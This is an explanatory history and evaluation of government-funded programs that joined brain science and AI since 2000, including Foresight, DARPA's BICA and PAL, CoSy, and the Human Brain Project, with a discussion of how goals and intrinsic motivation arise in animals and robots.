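# Large programs joining brain science and AI, and what they delivered

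## The programs, what they promised, and how to tell what they delivered

Since about 2000, governments and a few foundations have paid for large programs meant to help brain science and artificial intelligence (AI) inform each other. A program here means an effort by many laboratories with a stated common aim and a budget. The smallest cost a few hundred thousand pounds and consisted mainly of reviews and meetings. Others cost hundreds of millions, including the European Union's Human Brain Project, which involved more than 500 scientists over ten years.

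Backers hoped that brain science and AI would each benefit from the other. In 2003 Foresight, the British government's unit for looking ahead in science, argued in *Where brains meet technology* that faster computers alone would not produce capable robots or natural conversation with machines, and that knowledge of how people learn and act might lead to "brain-style" computing. It also expected brain researchers to benefit, because they would soon have more data than they could analyze without help from computer scientists. *No robot left behind?* (Route Fifty, 2007) reports a similar complaint from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that engineers could write special software for almost any well-defined problem but their systems still could not learn as flexibly as people.

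### Neurons, networks and reward

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons. When the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fiber. The fiber ends in synapses, junctions where the pulse releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, most with thousands of synapses. Synapses strengthen or weaken with experience, and most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning.

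An artificial neural network is a much simplified version of a biological one. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, which represents the strength of a synapse, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Training adjusts the weights according to a learning rule, a formula for how connections should change with experience, until the outputs suit the task. The network leaves out most of the remaining biology, including the timing of pulses, the chemistry, the many types of cell and the body that the brain controls. Several of the programs were based on a bet that AI would need to restore some of these features.

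A trainer often shows a network the right answer and lets it correct itself. Animals and many machines learn by reward, which gives them less information. The learner acts and receives a signal of how good the outcome was, but not of what would have been better. So it has to try different actions and work out which of its earlier ones led to the outcome.

Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish four things that affect what a learner ends up pursuing: reward, learned value, goals and values. Suppose a woman buys a warm roll for the first time at a bakery near the station. The pleasure of eating it is the *reward*, a signal of how good the outcome was. In a machine, the reward is usually a number that a programmer has defined. A week later, the smell at the street corner lifts her mood before she has eaten anything. The corner now has *learned value*, the total future reward a system expects from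 a situation. If the bakery then stays shut, the corner stops lifting her mood after a few mornings, because each disappointment (a reward prediction error) lowers the expectation.

A *goal* is a state of the world that a system represents and acts to reach. Suppose a woman's goal on Fridays is to get to the bakery counter before the rolls sell out at eight. If roadworks close her usual street and she goes by the canal instead, a route that has never led her to a roll before, that is good evidence that she has a goal as well as a habit. *Values*, in the everyday, plural sense, are what an agent cares about across situations and acts to bring about. If she cares that the town keeps its small shops, she buys bread at the bakery even when the supermarket's is cheaper, writes to the council about the baker's rent, and continues to do so after her doctor tells her to stop eating wheat.

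We don't yet know how values like that grow out of rewards like the roll. Caring about small shops might be learned value extended to more abstract situations. It might also require something more, such as inborn social drives or the ability to reflect on one's own wants. The same problem arises with machines. A programmer can write a reward in a line of code, but a system trained on it may come to pursue the reward itself, what the programmer had in mind, or something else that happened to coincide with both during training.

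### The programs and their money

The early programs used the phrase "cognitive systems". Researchers in the Foresight project found no existing definition that worked for both biology and computing, so they settled on their own. Foresight's *Cognitive systems* (2003) gives essentially the same definition: a cognitive system is anything, living or built, that processes information, for instance to perceive, learn, reason, decide, communicate or act.

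Published budgets for these programs do not all measure the same thing. DARPA's work had its own line in the US defense budget, "Cognitive Computing Systems". The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006) lists $145.8 million for fiscal 2005 and $163.4 million for 2006, and the department's sheet for 2008 lists $165.4 million for 2007 and $174.7 million for 2008. Later department figures are $122.8 million for 2009 and, in its 2012 request, $132.6 million for 2010. The six years total about $905 million, but very little of that paid for brain science. The brain-based part, Bio-Inspired Cognition, shared a heading with two other programs, and in 2006 the whole heading received $19.8 million, 12 percent of the line. Much of the rest went to software assistants for commanders, walking and driving robots, and networks that repair themselves after an attack.

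The European Commission set aside about €25 million for a first call for proposals, and the projects began in September 2004, according to *Related Initiatives*, a page kept for the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC). Neither the European nor the DARPA effort set out specifically to relate cognitive systems to neuroscience, according to the same page. Much larger calls followed. In *EU-funded activities in robotics research and innovation*, Král (2013), who headed the Commission's robotics unit, lists seven calls between 2007 and 2013 that add up to €591 million, but he put the resulting portfolio at about €500 million. Some of the money in those calls went to projects that he did not count as cognitive systems or robotics, which may explain the difference.

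The Human Brain Project received €607 million in EU funding, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues) gives no single figure for the whole US BRAIN Initiative. Its total of about $1 billion covers only the programs on brain circuits. Foresight (2004) reported that its own project had a budget of £250,000 and, a year after it ended, had cost £355,000, less than a thousandth of the Human Brain Project's EU funding.

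In the table, a dash marks a missing figure, not a small one.

| Program | Years | Funder | Money | Stated aim concerning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Cognitive Systems Project | April 2002 to November 2003 | UK Office of Science and Technology | £355,000 | Find where research on brains and on artificial systems could share insights |
| DARPA's cognitive programs | From 2003 | US Department of Defense | About $905 million, fiscal 2005 to 2010 | Computers that learn, reason and respond well to the unforeseen |
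| EU cognitive systems calls | Projects from 2004, calls until 2013 | European Commission | About €25 million in the first call; €591 million in the calls of 2007 to 2013 | Physical systems that perceive, understand and act with human-like performance |
| CIFAR's network on neural computation, later Learning in Machines & Brains | From 2004 | CIFAR, a Canadian research institute | – | Understand how brains and machines learn |
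| Blue Brain | From 2005 | Swiss government | – | None central; simulate rodent brain tissue in detail |
| SyNAPSE | From 2008 | DARPA | – | Neuromorphic hardware: chips that work like networks of neurons |
| Human Brain Project | October 2013 to 2023 | European Commission | €607 million | Computing infrastructure for brain research and, in the end, emulation of the brain's abilities |
| BRAIN Initiative | From fiscal 2014 | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other agencies | About $1 billion for the circuits programs alone, to 2023 | None among the seven priorities of its NIH plan |
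| Japan's Brain/MINDS, and a smaller project joining AI and brain science | From 2014 and 2016 | Japanese government | – | Brain/MINDS: mainly to map the marmoset brain; the smaller project: to connect AI with brain science |
| MICrONS | From 2016 | IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services | – | Better machine learning from the wiring and activity of mouse cortex |
| China Brain Project | Main grants from 2021 | Chinese government | – | Brain-inspired AI, alongside work on cognition and brain disease |

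### Four tests

Pipa and colleagues credit the Human Brain Project with over 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 spin-off companies. Such counts settle little, since 500 scientists with ten years of funding will publish a great deal whatever the merits of the plan. Four questions get closer to what a program delivered:

1. Did it meet its stated aim?
2. Did anyone outside the program use the output?
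3. Would the results have come without the program?
4. Did it reveal anything about where goals or values come from?

Whether a program met its aim depends heavily on whose statement of the aim one uses. The grant proposal for the Human Brain Project promised infrastructure for a worldwide effort "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". When Pipa and colleagues assessed the project for the Commission ten years later, they described its specific objective as a shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience and judged that the project had delivered one. The proposal supports both readings, but the project could clearly have failed only under the first.

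DARPA's program on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), which began in October 2005, had a similar ambiguity from the start. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, its manager, David Gunning, said he did not want general computers that think like people, only more capable systems for specific applications. Randall O'Reilly, who led one of the teams, said in the same article that the long-term goal was to "finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". In Europe, a project description on CORDIS, the Commission's database, calls the funder's objective "far beyond the current state of the art" and then sets nearer targets. The fairest way to judge a program is against the aim its funder published or accepted at the start, with any later changes to that aim noted as changes. It also matters how ambitious the aim was. Foresight, for example,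 could meet all of its aims by commissioning reviews, looking 10 to 20 years ahead and bringing people together to talk.

Outside use is easier to observe, though the evidence varies in strength. Bader and colleagues count stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but giving a star takes only one click. Pipa and colleagues report 1,491 user institutions for EBRAINS, the online platform that the Human Brain Project left behind. Even if that figure includes all 155 of the project's own institutions, most of the users were outside the project, but it does not measure how much anyone's research depended on the platform. A commercial sale is stronger evidence of use. SRI was the contractor that led DARPA's largest assistant project, and its page *Artificial intelligence* traces Apple's Siri to that work through a company that Apple bought in 2010.

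It is hardest to establish what would have happened without a program, because there is seldom a comparison group. Doctors can test a drug by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not, but there was only one Human Brain Project. The BRAIN Initiative is a poor control for it because, as Modic and Feldman point out, politics and institutions gave the two programs distinct features despite their apparent similarity. Before-and-after comparisons are no better, because AI advanced quickly over the same years with funding from companies, and any program running at the time can look like a cause.

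When a funder turns down many applicants, an evaluator could also follow the teams that narrowly missed funding and see what they achieved without it. This would be possible for the European calls, for which Král reported up to 200 proposals a year and about 20 new projects.

Bader and colleagues built an approximate control group. They selected NIH awards in systems and computational neuroscience from outside the BRAIN Initiative and matched them to BRAIN awards by type, such as small exploratory grants or large centers. Then they compared publications and citations. This is more informative than a count of papers alone, but the reviewers who chose the BRAIN awards may have chosen laboratories that would have published well on any grant, and matching by type of award doesn't correct for that. The evaluators were also program officers and analysts of the initiative.

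Earlier work makes it even harder to tell what a program delivered. The Human Brain Project built on Blue Brain and on three EU projects in brain simulation and brain-like computing. In the United States, DARPA (2003) announced $29 million in first-phase contracts for its learning assistant in July 2003. The budget line that later paid for the assistant dates only from fiscal 2005, when the Department of Defense assembled it from three existing projects, according to the department's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005). O'Reilly's group had already spent 15 years on its brain models when BICA paid for putting them together.

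Shared funding causes the same problem. After the Foresight project, four British research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, jointly invited proposals on cognitive systems, so at least six organizations or programs could claim credit for a good result from that call. As evidence of its own contribution, Foresight relied partly on testimony from the British Computer Society, which said that such eminent people from both fields would never have met otherwise. That is believable, but it doesn't show whether the science would have differed. A program has the strongest claim to credit when a result needed equipment, data or coordination that nobody else was funding. Its claim is weak when a laboratory used a new grant to continue existing work.

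None of these funders made the origin of goals and values its central aim, so a program that leaves the question unanswered has not failed on its own terms. One of the research reviews that Foresight commissioned has motivation in its title. Král sorted the European portfolio under perceiving, understanding, acting and learning. DARPA wanted its assistant to infer its user's preferences and take advice about goals, so the goals came from the user. A robot that fetches a cup because a programmer made the cup its target reveals nothing about where goals come from, however well it fetches. Evidence on this question has to show a goal forming that no designer wrote in, or trace a drive or a reward in an animal to the circuit that produces it. Findings about learned value help, since they explain how the street corner came to matter to the woman with the roll, but they assume that warm bread was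 already rewarding.

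## Cognitive systems programs of the early 2000s: reviews, joint calls and designs for whole minds

Foresight's project on cognitive systems began in April 2002 to find out whether people who study brains and people who build computers had enough in common to work together. According to Science|Business' *Brains meet IT in cognitive science* (2006), the two groups had fallen out in the 1980s over inflated claims for thinking machines and, with a few exceptions, had worked apart since. The project looked for problems that both groups wanted to solve. It ran no experiments and had no research grants to give.

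### From eleven reviews to a joint call

Participants in early workshops chose the topics. Foresight then commissioned eleven reviews from leading researchers, seven in the life sciences and four in the physical sciences, mostly computing. Each review described what a field could already do, what might come next and which questions were still open. Other scientists refereed the reviews, and a science writer reworded them so that life scientists and physical scientists could follow each other's work. Some problems appeared in both groups of reviews. For example, one paper dealt with human speech and another with speech recognition by computers. Foresight took this as a sign that the two sides shared more than they had realized.

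Participants at two research workshops then used the reviews to look for questions that needed both kinds of expertise. Foresight paid mixed groups to write up four of them as "grand challenges", meaning proposals too ambitious for one team with one grant. They concerned memory and how technology might support it over a lifetime, how animals and robots work out where they are, what rhythmic activity does in the brain, and brain-based models of speech and language. None was about motivation. At a conference, participants supported three of the proposals and rejected one, which Foresight did not name in its review a year later.

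Foresight held seven workshops and two conferences for 352 experts and other interested people before it launched the findings in November 2003. The work took 20 months instead of 18, and by December 2004 it had cost £355,000, which was 42 percent over budget. Foresight admitted that it had no plan or money set aside for what should happen afterwards, and it included both in all its later projects.

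So the next steps depended largely on goodwill. More than 150 scientists attended five further workshops to see whether they could draft good joint proposals, with no promise of research funding. Meanwhile, the Wellcome Trust offered money on condition that somebody matched it. This led to the joint call with four of the research councils, which distribute public money for British science. Fifteen proposals had arrived by December 2004.

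Scientists at a dinner debate linked to the project said that joint proposals face a particular difficulty with referees. Each half of a mixed team can face different criteria, and a group from one field may be unable to meet the criteria set for the whole collaboration, according to the British Computer Society's report of the evening, BCS (2005). To help, Foresight gave the councils a list of 60 referees who understood work on the border between the fields. The project also planned "Foresight Fellowships" to pay for small pilot projects, according to a description reproduced by Baxter (2007). A year after the launch, Foresight reported no such fellowships, only encouragement to apply to an exchange scheme run by two of the councils.

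Foresight also paid for independent research on whether the project had created lasting contacts. The researchers invited 110 people to comment, and 30 did. They identified three new networks that crossed disciplines, but thought it was too early to judge what the networks would achieve. People who had gained something were probably more likely to answer, so the replies are a poor guide to how the other 80 felt. The count of networks is more reliable, because missing replies could only have made it too low.

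### The promised follow-up

The government's Council for Science and Technology wanted to know whether the joint call led to good projects, and Foresight promised to assess the longer-term results in two years. But Foresight's archive page for the project lists only the original report and one review. The nearest thing to a follow-up came in 2008, when Foresight commissioned the London School of Economics to study eight of its projects. The study, *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008), drew on 50 interviews, web surveys and searches of websites and the press.

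Dunleavy and colleagues put Cognitive Systems in the third of four classes, "moderate impacts in some sectors". They struggled to find any major effect on government, as might be expected of a project that one interviewee called "blank canvas stuff". Press coverage was also thin, with 12 items compared with 89 for Foresight's project on obesity. The academic results were better. Three research councils had issued calls for proposals after the project, and one had given about £60,000 to Memories for Life, a network that grew out of the grand challenge on memory. A researcher in the network told them that Foresight had "kickstarted this whole process". Dunleavy and colleagues did not count the projects that won money through the joint call or judge their quality, so they did not answer the council's question.

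Wellcome Trust's *Cognitive Systems Foresight* lists an October 2006 award of £67,918 to Tom Troscianko, a psychologist who studied vision, and a companion Wellcome Trust record lists £40,626 for the computer scientist David Hogg. The joint call probably funded this work, given the title and a partnership named "Cognitive Systems". The team planned to show street surveillance video to professional CCTV operators, record where they looked and when they thought something was wrong, and train a computer on those eye movements to pick out abnormal events.

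This was the exchange that Foresight had hoped for, with human attention used to train a machine. *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013) reported part of the results. Trained operators agreed with one another more than untrained viewers did, both about where to look and about what was suspicious. This finding is about people, and the contribution to AI would have been the automatic alarm that the applicants had also promised.

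Troscianko probably did not need Foresight to meet computer scientists. He was already leading the vision work on a robot that Owen Holland at the University of Essex hoped to make conscious. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) was funding the robot with €700,000 from a fund for risky research, according to CORDIS's *Scientists aim to develop conscious robot*, several times the value of the two surveillance grants. A British team joining brain science and computing could evidently find money without the joint call, though perhaps only if it was unusually bold. Foresight met its own aims, and some people outside it used what it produced, but its claim to have caused new science is weak.

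### The forecasts, checked in 2026

The project looked 10 to 20 years ahead, and that period is now over. The most detailed forecasts came from Bill Sharpe, a consultant who wrote quickly and presented them as a personal view to start a debate. *Foresight Cognitive Systems Project Applications and Impact* begins with computing power, using an estimate that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each performing about 10 operations a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ operations a second. Sharpe calculated that a £1,000 PC would reach that speed in 2030 if computers kept improving at their usual rate.

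It probably won't. A PC at about that price might contain a mid-range graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti from 2025, which performs roughly 2.4 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, about 400 times too few. With the very short numbers that neural networks can use, Nvidia's figure is about 7.6 × 10¹⁴, still 13 times too few with four years left. But Sharpe also warned that raw speed was a crude way to compare computers with brains. Networks of computers in 2003 could already perform more than 10¹⁶ operations a second together, and nobody knew how to organize them into anything like a mind.

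Sharpe was about half right about driving. He thought people would prefer automatic control in more and more situations, and imagined a motorway 20 years later where cars warn each other of an accident and brake together. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and new cars in the European Union must have automatic emergency braking, but cars that coordinate their braking are still rare. He was wrong about telephones. He called putting many functions into one smartphone "a passing phase" that would end when connected devices shrank to the size of jewelry and coins. Watches and earphones did become computers, but most of them work as accessories to the phone.

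His forecast about teaching came true in a way he didn't expect. He predicted much more powerful tutoring programs, built around detailed models of how people learn, that could find out what was blocking a particular pupil. Pupils now get patient explanations from computers, but mostly from general language models, which were trained on enormous amounts of text and have no purpose-built model of the learner.

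Language models also count against the project's central premise, that faster computers would not lead to natural conversation without help from brain science. These models now converse fluently, and most of the progress came from larger networks, more text and more computing power. Artificial neural networks do descend from early ideas about the brain, and engineers needed new designs and training methods as well as faster chips, but very little of the progress came from the kind of collaboration that Foresight proposed.

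### A design for a whole mind

At the dinner debate in 2005, the scientists thought neuroscience lacked an architecture. Researchers knew a good deal about molecules, cells and the brain as a whole, but had nothing to join these levels. Computer scientists routinely join levels when they design complicated machines, so this looked like something they could contribute. Some people at the debate wondered whether the two fields meant the same thing by "architecture". In AI, a cognitive architecture is a design for how the parts of a whole mind, including memory, perception, motives and action, work together. The parts and their connections stay fixed while the contents change as the system learns.

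*A study of motive processing and attention* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1993), an early example from the University of Birmingham, describes a robot nursemaid in charge of a nursery of small robot babies. The babies wander about, their batteries run down and they can fall into ditches. The nursemaid has a camera and a claw. Suppose it is carrying one baby to the charging point when the camera shows another close to a ditch.

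*Perception* turns the picture into a description of a baby, its distance from the edge and the direction it is moving. The description goes into *memory*, alongside the nursemaid's stored information, such as the last recorded positions of the other babies. Several small programs, the *motive generators*, check memory, each for one kind of situation. The generator for ditches finds a match and creates a goal to get that baby away from the edge. It also attaches a number called insistence, a quick estimate of how important and urgent the goal is.

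The nursemaid cannot think about everything at once, so a filter keeps out goals whose insistence is below a threshold. The threshold rises when the nursemaid is doing something delicate. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the new goal has an insistence of 0.9. The goal gets through, and a slower process compares it with the current job, postpones the charging and plans a route. The claw then puts down one baby and fetches the other. If the insistence had been 0.4, the baby near the ditch would have gone unattended until the nursemaid was free, or until the goal's generator produced it again with a higher insistence.

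People who favor architectures point out that many problems appear only when the parts run together. A good planner is useless if perception delivers its description too late, and testing a vision program on photographs doesn't show whether it can judge when to interrupt another task to look. The main objection to architectures is that the designer has to guess the right parts in advance. If the brain does not divide its work into a planner, a memory and a set of motive generators, a system that does may reflect the designer's theory of the mind more than the mind itself. Large trained networks have strengthened this objection because they can acquire useful internal divisions that nobody specified.

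Britain's attempt to organize work on whole minds was Grand Challenge 5, "Architecture of Brain and Mind". It came out of a separate exercise that began in 2002, when the computer scientists Robin Milner and Tony Hoare proposed that their colleagues agree on a few long-term problems. A Foresight workshop in May 2003 included a talk on the challenge, according to UKCRC's *News Items Archive*. Over the next five years its supporters held workshops, a two-day symposium and a conference tutorial. Little else came of it, and *Architecture of Brain and Mind* (2008), a set of slides on the challenge, explains that no funder had set aside money for it. EPSRC acknowledged the challenge, but each proposal had to compete on its merits with all other proposals.

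In August 2003 the UKCRC archive noted that Japanese researchers were campaigning for a project very similar to Grand Challenge 5, a humanoid robot with the mental, physical and emotional abilities of a five-year-old. They wanted 50 billion yen a year for three decades. Nobody funded a large architecture project under Grand Challenge 5, so it never tested whether one could work.

### DARPA: whole minds on paper, and an assistant in use

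DARPA had money, and its program on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) came closest to a large test of designs for whole minds. In the first of two planned phases, starting in late 2005, teams of psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists spent about a year designing architectures based on the brain. In the second, they were to build agents from the designs and let them learn in a simulated world.

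The first phase produced designs, some partial models and a way to compare them. *The BICA cognitive decathlon* (Mueller, Jones and colleagues, 2007) proposed a set of tests at about the level of a small child, such as recognizing objects, searching a space and imitating an action. Using a set of tests was sensible because a system designed for one task can easily beat a more general one at that task.

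One of the few pieces of running software joined two older architectures, ACT-R and Leabra. ACT-R, from Carnegie Mellon University, models thinking as a sequence of if-then rules that act on memory. Leabra, from Randall O'Reilly's group, models the brain as interacting neural networks. *SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues, 2008) describes an agent that used both to look for an object in the rooms of a video game. Leabra recognized what was in view, and ACT-R selected where to go next. This showed that the two could exchange information, but it wasn't evidence that a whole brain-based mind would work, and the experimenters chose what the agent looked for.

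DARPA then canceled the second phase, reportedly because it thought the plan too ambitious. The teams never built the full agents or tested them in the decathlon, so the cancellation is little evidence of whether the designs would have worked. The program failed to meet its published aim. Some of the researchers kept meeting under the same name, and the groups behind ACT-R and Leabra continued developing their models, as they probably would have without the program.

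The Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) had a more practical aim and fared much better. DARPA wanted software that would help commanders and office staff with email, meetings and schedules, and improve with use. SRI led the main project, CALO, which lasted five years and involved some 300 researchers at about 25 institutions. It had little to do with neuroscience. "Cognitive" here described what the assistant should be able to do, and the researchers used whatever methods worked.

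*PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011) describes the calendar part of CALO, a program that offers several possible times for a meeting and records which one the user picks. Each choice changes the weights the program gives to factors such as the time of day or the number of meetings it would have to move. After enough choices, it can put the user's likely favorite at the top of the list. The program learns the user's preferences from behavior instead of instructions, but has no preferences of its own about meetings.

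People and experience moved directly from CALO to Siri, but much less of the learning technology did, so the link between them is sometimes overstated. Adam Cheyer, who helped lead CALO's engineering, co-founded the company that SRI spun off in 2007. The company released Siri as an iPhone app in February 2010, Apple bought it two months later, and the assistant came built into the iPhone from October 2011. The first Siri matched requests to hand-built descriptions of tasks, such as booking a table, and passed them on to existing web services. Of all the early programs, PAL has the best claim to a product that millions of people used, but Siri is poor evidence that brain science improves AI.

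### CoSy's robots

European projects built their architectures into robots. CoSy (Cognitive Systems for Cognitive Assistants) came from the European Commission's first call and ran for four years from September 2004. Its researchers, including Aaron Sloman at Birmingham, wanted robots that combined vision, speech, planning and action in a single design. Christensen, Kruijff and Wyatt (2010) collected the results in the book *Cognitive Systems*.

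The CoSy project built two demonstrators. The PlayMate was a robot arm with cameras at a table. A person could teach it the words for colors and shapes, ask it about objects on the table and tell it to move them. The Explorer was a mobile robot that followed a person through a building, made a map with its laser scanner and learned from that person which areas were the kitchen and the office. It could later use the map to look for objects.

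Suppose somebody asks the PlayMate to put the blue things to the left of the red things. The vision software has found four patches of color, and the language software has found two descriptions, "the blue things" and "the red things". Neither can use the other's results directly, so another component has to match each description to its patches before the planner can choose a series of movements. The researchers called this matching *binding*. In CoSy's architecture, each group of components had its own working memory, and binding connected them. Researchers could therefore change the vision software, for instance, without rewriting the planner.

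The robots could do these things in a laboratory with a limited set of objects and phrases. The Commission had asked for human-like performance, which was never likely in four years. CoSy delivered a usable method for assembling a robot's mind from separately written parts, and practical knowledge of where connecting those parts causes problems. Today's most capable robots often handle the same problem with one large network trained on pictures, words and movements together, so there is no separate binding component to design.

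In both demonstrators, a person supplied most of the goals, and the robot had to understand what that person wanted and break it down into steps. Sloman, however, had a theory of how an agent could form its own goals without orders from people or reward.

### Can a goal arise without a reward?

Sloman (2009) argued in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* that an agent can adopt a goal without expecting any benefit from it. Many psychologists, economists and AI researchers assume that an agent adopts a goal because it expects some benefit, such as pleasure or relief from pain. Sloman's argument starts from reflexes. A person blinks when something flies towards the eye, without first working out that blinking will help. The reflex evolved because it protected the sight of ancestors who had it, but the mechanism contains no representation of that benefit.

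Evolution could also have produced internal reflexes, which create a goal instead of a movement. When the animal sees a certain kind of situation, it comes to want something, and then uses all its intelligence to get it. The nursemaid's ditch generator works this way. It contains the rule "if a baby is near a ditch, adopt the goal of moving it", but no estimate of how good the nursemaid will feel afterwards. Sloman called such goals architecture-based, because they come from how the mind is built.

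Sloman's examples are mostly of young children and animals that explore, copy and repeat things for no apparent reward. They may pick up knowledge that becomes useful years later, in ways they could not have foreseen. He often discussed a video of a 19-month-old boy who tries to join two trucks of a wooden toy train by pressing a ring against a ring, when he needs a ring and a hook. Sloman was mainly interested in what the boy had yet to understand about hooks, but the video also raises a question about motives, because the boy kept trying after repeated failures though nobody had promised him anything for succeeding.

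Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, can answer that there was a reward and it was inside the boy. They describe an agent as trying to maximize a sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the boy wants to join the trucks, they can assign a reward of 1 to joined trucks and 0 to everything else. Sloman responded that this makes the claim that all agents pursue reward true by definition. If "reward" means whatever an agent turns out to pursue, we learn nothing from the claim about what goes on inside the agent.

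In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be translated into a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and may turn left at both or right at both, but must not mix them. Any such reward that makes left and right equally good at each junction also makes the mixed routes equally good. The robot needs to remember its first turn or receive some other kind of instruction.

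A better reply from reinforcement learning accepts Sloman's point about evolution but draws a different conclusion. In *Where do rewards come from?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished what evolution selects for from what the individual feels. Suppose F is the evolutionary measure of success and r is the inner reward an agent learns from. Evolution then favors the r whose learners achieve the highest average F over the environments they are likely to meet, and that r need not resemble F.

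They tried this in a simulated grid with two boxes, where F counted only how often an agent ate. In one version, there was no food for the first half of an agent's life, and after that food appeared inside closed boxes. The researchers tested many possible inner rewards, and the ones that led to the most eating also rewarded opening boxes. Agents with such a reward played with the boxes before there was any food, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared. An observer would have seen the activity without apparent payoff that Sloman described, but a reward produced it.

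Watching an animal play therefore can't decide between the two accounts. Testing what it learns can help, because reward produces learning, which a bare goal reflex doesn't have to do. If exploring is rewarding, whatever reliably leads to it should gain learned value, as the street corner did for the woman with the roll. Butler (1953), in *Discrimination learning by rhesus monkeys to visual-exploration motivation*, shut monkeys in a closed box with two covered windows marked by cards of different colors. A monkey that pushed the correct window could look out at the laboratory for half a minute. The monkeys learned which color to push and kept at it for hours, with no food involved. This supports the reward account, at least for looking around. Copying an adult or joining toy trucks may not work the same way, and an animal could easily have both kinds of mechanism.

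None of the programs ran a test like that on its machines. A fair test would need two robots with the same body and the same ability to plan, one with goal reflexes and the other with an inner reward. Researchers would compare what each robot learned to do and whether it became attracted to places or objects connected with its goals. BICA ended before there were full agents to compare. CALO took its goals from its user, and the PlayMate took its goals from the person across the table. Grand Challenge 5 had no money for robots.

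CoSy's successor, a European project called CogX, came nearest. *Home alone* (Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues, 2011) described Dora, a mobile robot that produced goals for itself when it noticed gaps in its knowledge, such as a part of the building it had not visited or a room whose purpose it did not know. When left alone, it set out to fill those gaps. Its programmers had decided in advance which kinds of gap would produce goals, and Dora had not learned to do this from reward, so Sloman was right that a machine can get its motives this way. But Dora also ranked its goals by how much information each would bring and how much effort it would take, and a reinforcement learning researcher could reasonably call that a form of reward.

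## Robots built to find their own goals

Dora's programmers decided in advance which gaps in its knowledge would become goals. Other projects tried to leave more of that choice to the robot. They took the idea from infants and young animals, which spend hours making things happen and watching the results without being offered food or praise.

In *Conjugate reinforcement of infant exploratory behavior*, Rovee and Rovee (1969) ran a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the crib, so that the mobile moved when the baby kicked. The babies, who were about ten weeks old, soon kicked much more often. Babies who saw the mobile move whether or not they kicked showed no such increase, so the babies apparently found it rewarding to cause the movement rather than just see it. This result and Butler's finding that monkeys would work for hours for a view of the laboratory are good evidence of *intrinsic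 motivation*, or reward generated inside the learner.

A programmer can give a robot something similar by rewarding it for novelty (meeting something new), for surprise (seeing something it did not predict) or for getting better at something. Novelty and surprise are easier to program, but they can keep a robot stuck on something it can never learn.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Suppose a robot predicts what its camera will show after each movement. Its prediction error, e, runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a useless one. The simplest kind of curiosity uses the error itself as the reward, so the robot seeks out whatever surprises it. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the improvement in the robot's predictions instead. In its simplest form, the learning-progress formula is:

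reward = e(earlier) − e(now)

The robot might have a rattle, a television that shows only static, and an old toy that it already understands. Over its first hundred shakes of the rattle, its average prediction error is 0.8, and over the next hundred it falls to 0.5. The static is pure noise, so the error there stays at 0.9 however long the robot watches.

| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
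|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking the rattle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Watching static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Playing with the old toy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for error will choose the static, even at the start, when the rattle's reward is 0.8. The rattle's reward then shrinks as the robot learns about it. A robot rewarded for progress will instead choose the rattle until it has learned all it can. At that point the rattle's error levels off, the reward falls to zero, and the robot turns to something else. It therefore tends to move from easier activities to harder ones without a schedule from its programmer.

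The formula is harder to use than it looks, because errors vary by chance. If single errors on the static typically differ from their average by about 0.1, the robot can easily see progress where there is none when it compares two tries. An average over 25 tries typically varies by only 0.02, but the robot needs two such averages to compare, so it must make 50 tries on static before it can safely give up.

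It also has to separate one activity from another. If it grouped the rattle and the static together, their average error would fall from 0.85 to 0.70, and watching static would appear to produce progress of 0.15.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) dealt with this in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* by having the robot group its experiences as they accumulated and measure its progress within each group. They put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys to bite and hit, and another robot that answered its sounds. The dog began with uncoordinated movements and later concentrated on actions that suited the object, such as biting what it could bite. The researchers had not programmed that order, although they had chosen the toys and the basic movements. The European Union later supported Oudeyer's work on curious robots through the EXPLORERS project, for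 which CORDIS's *Baby steps for robots* lists €1,572,215 between December 2009 and May 2015.

### A body that laboratories could share

RobotCub, which began in September 2004 like CoSy, gave this research a common robot. Its premise was that thinking develops through a body, so studying how a mind develops requires a body with hands, eyes and a sense of touch. RobotCub's *An International Project on Humanoid Cognitive Systems* (2009) puts the project's funding at €8.5 million and describes a consortium of ten European research centers, with three more in the United States and three in Japan. They built the iCub, a robot the size of a three-and-a-half-year-old child. It can move in 53 independent ways and can crawl, sit up and handle objects.

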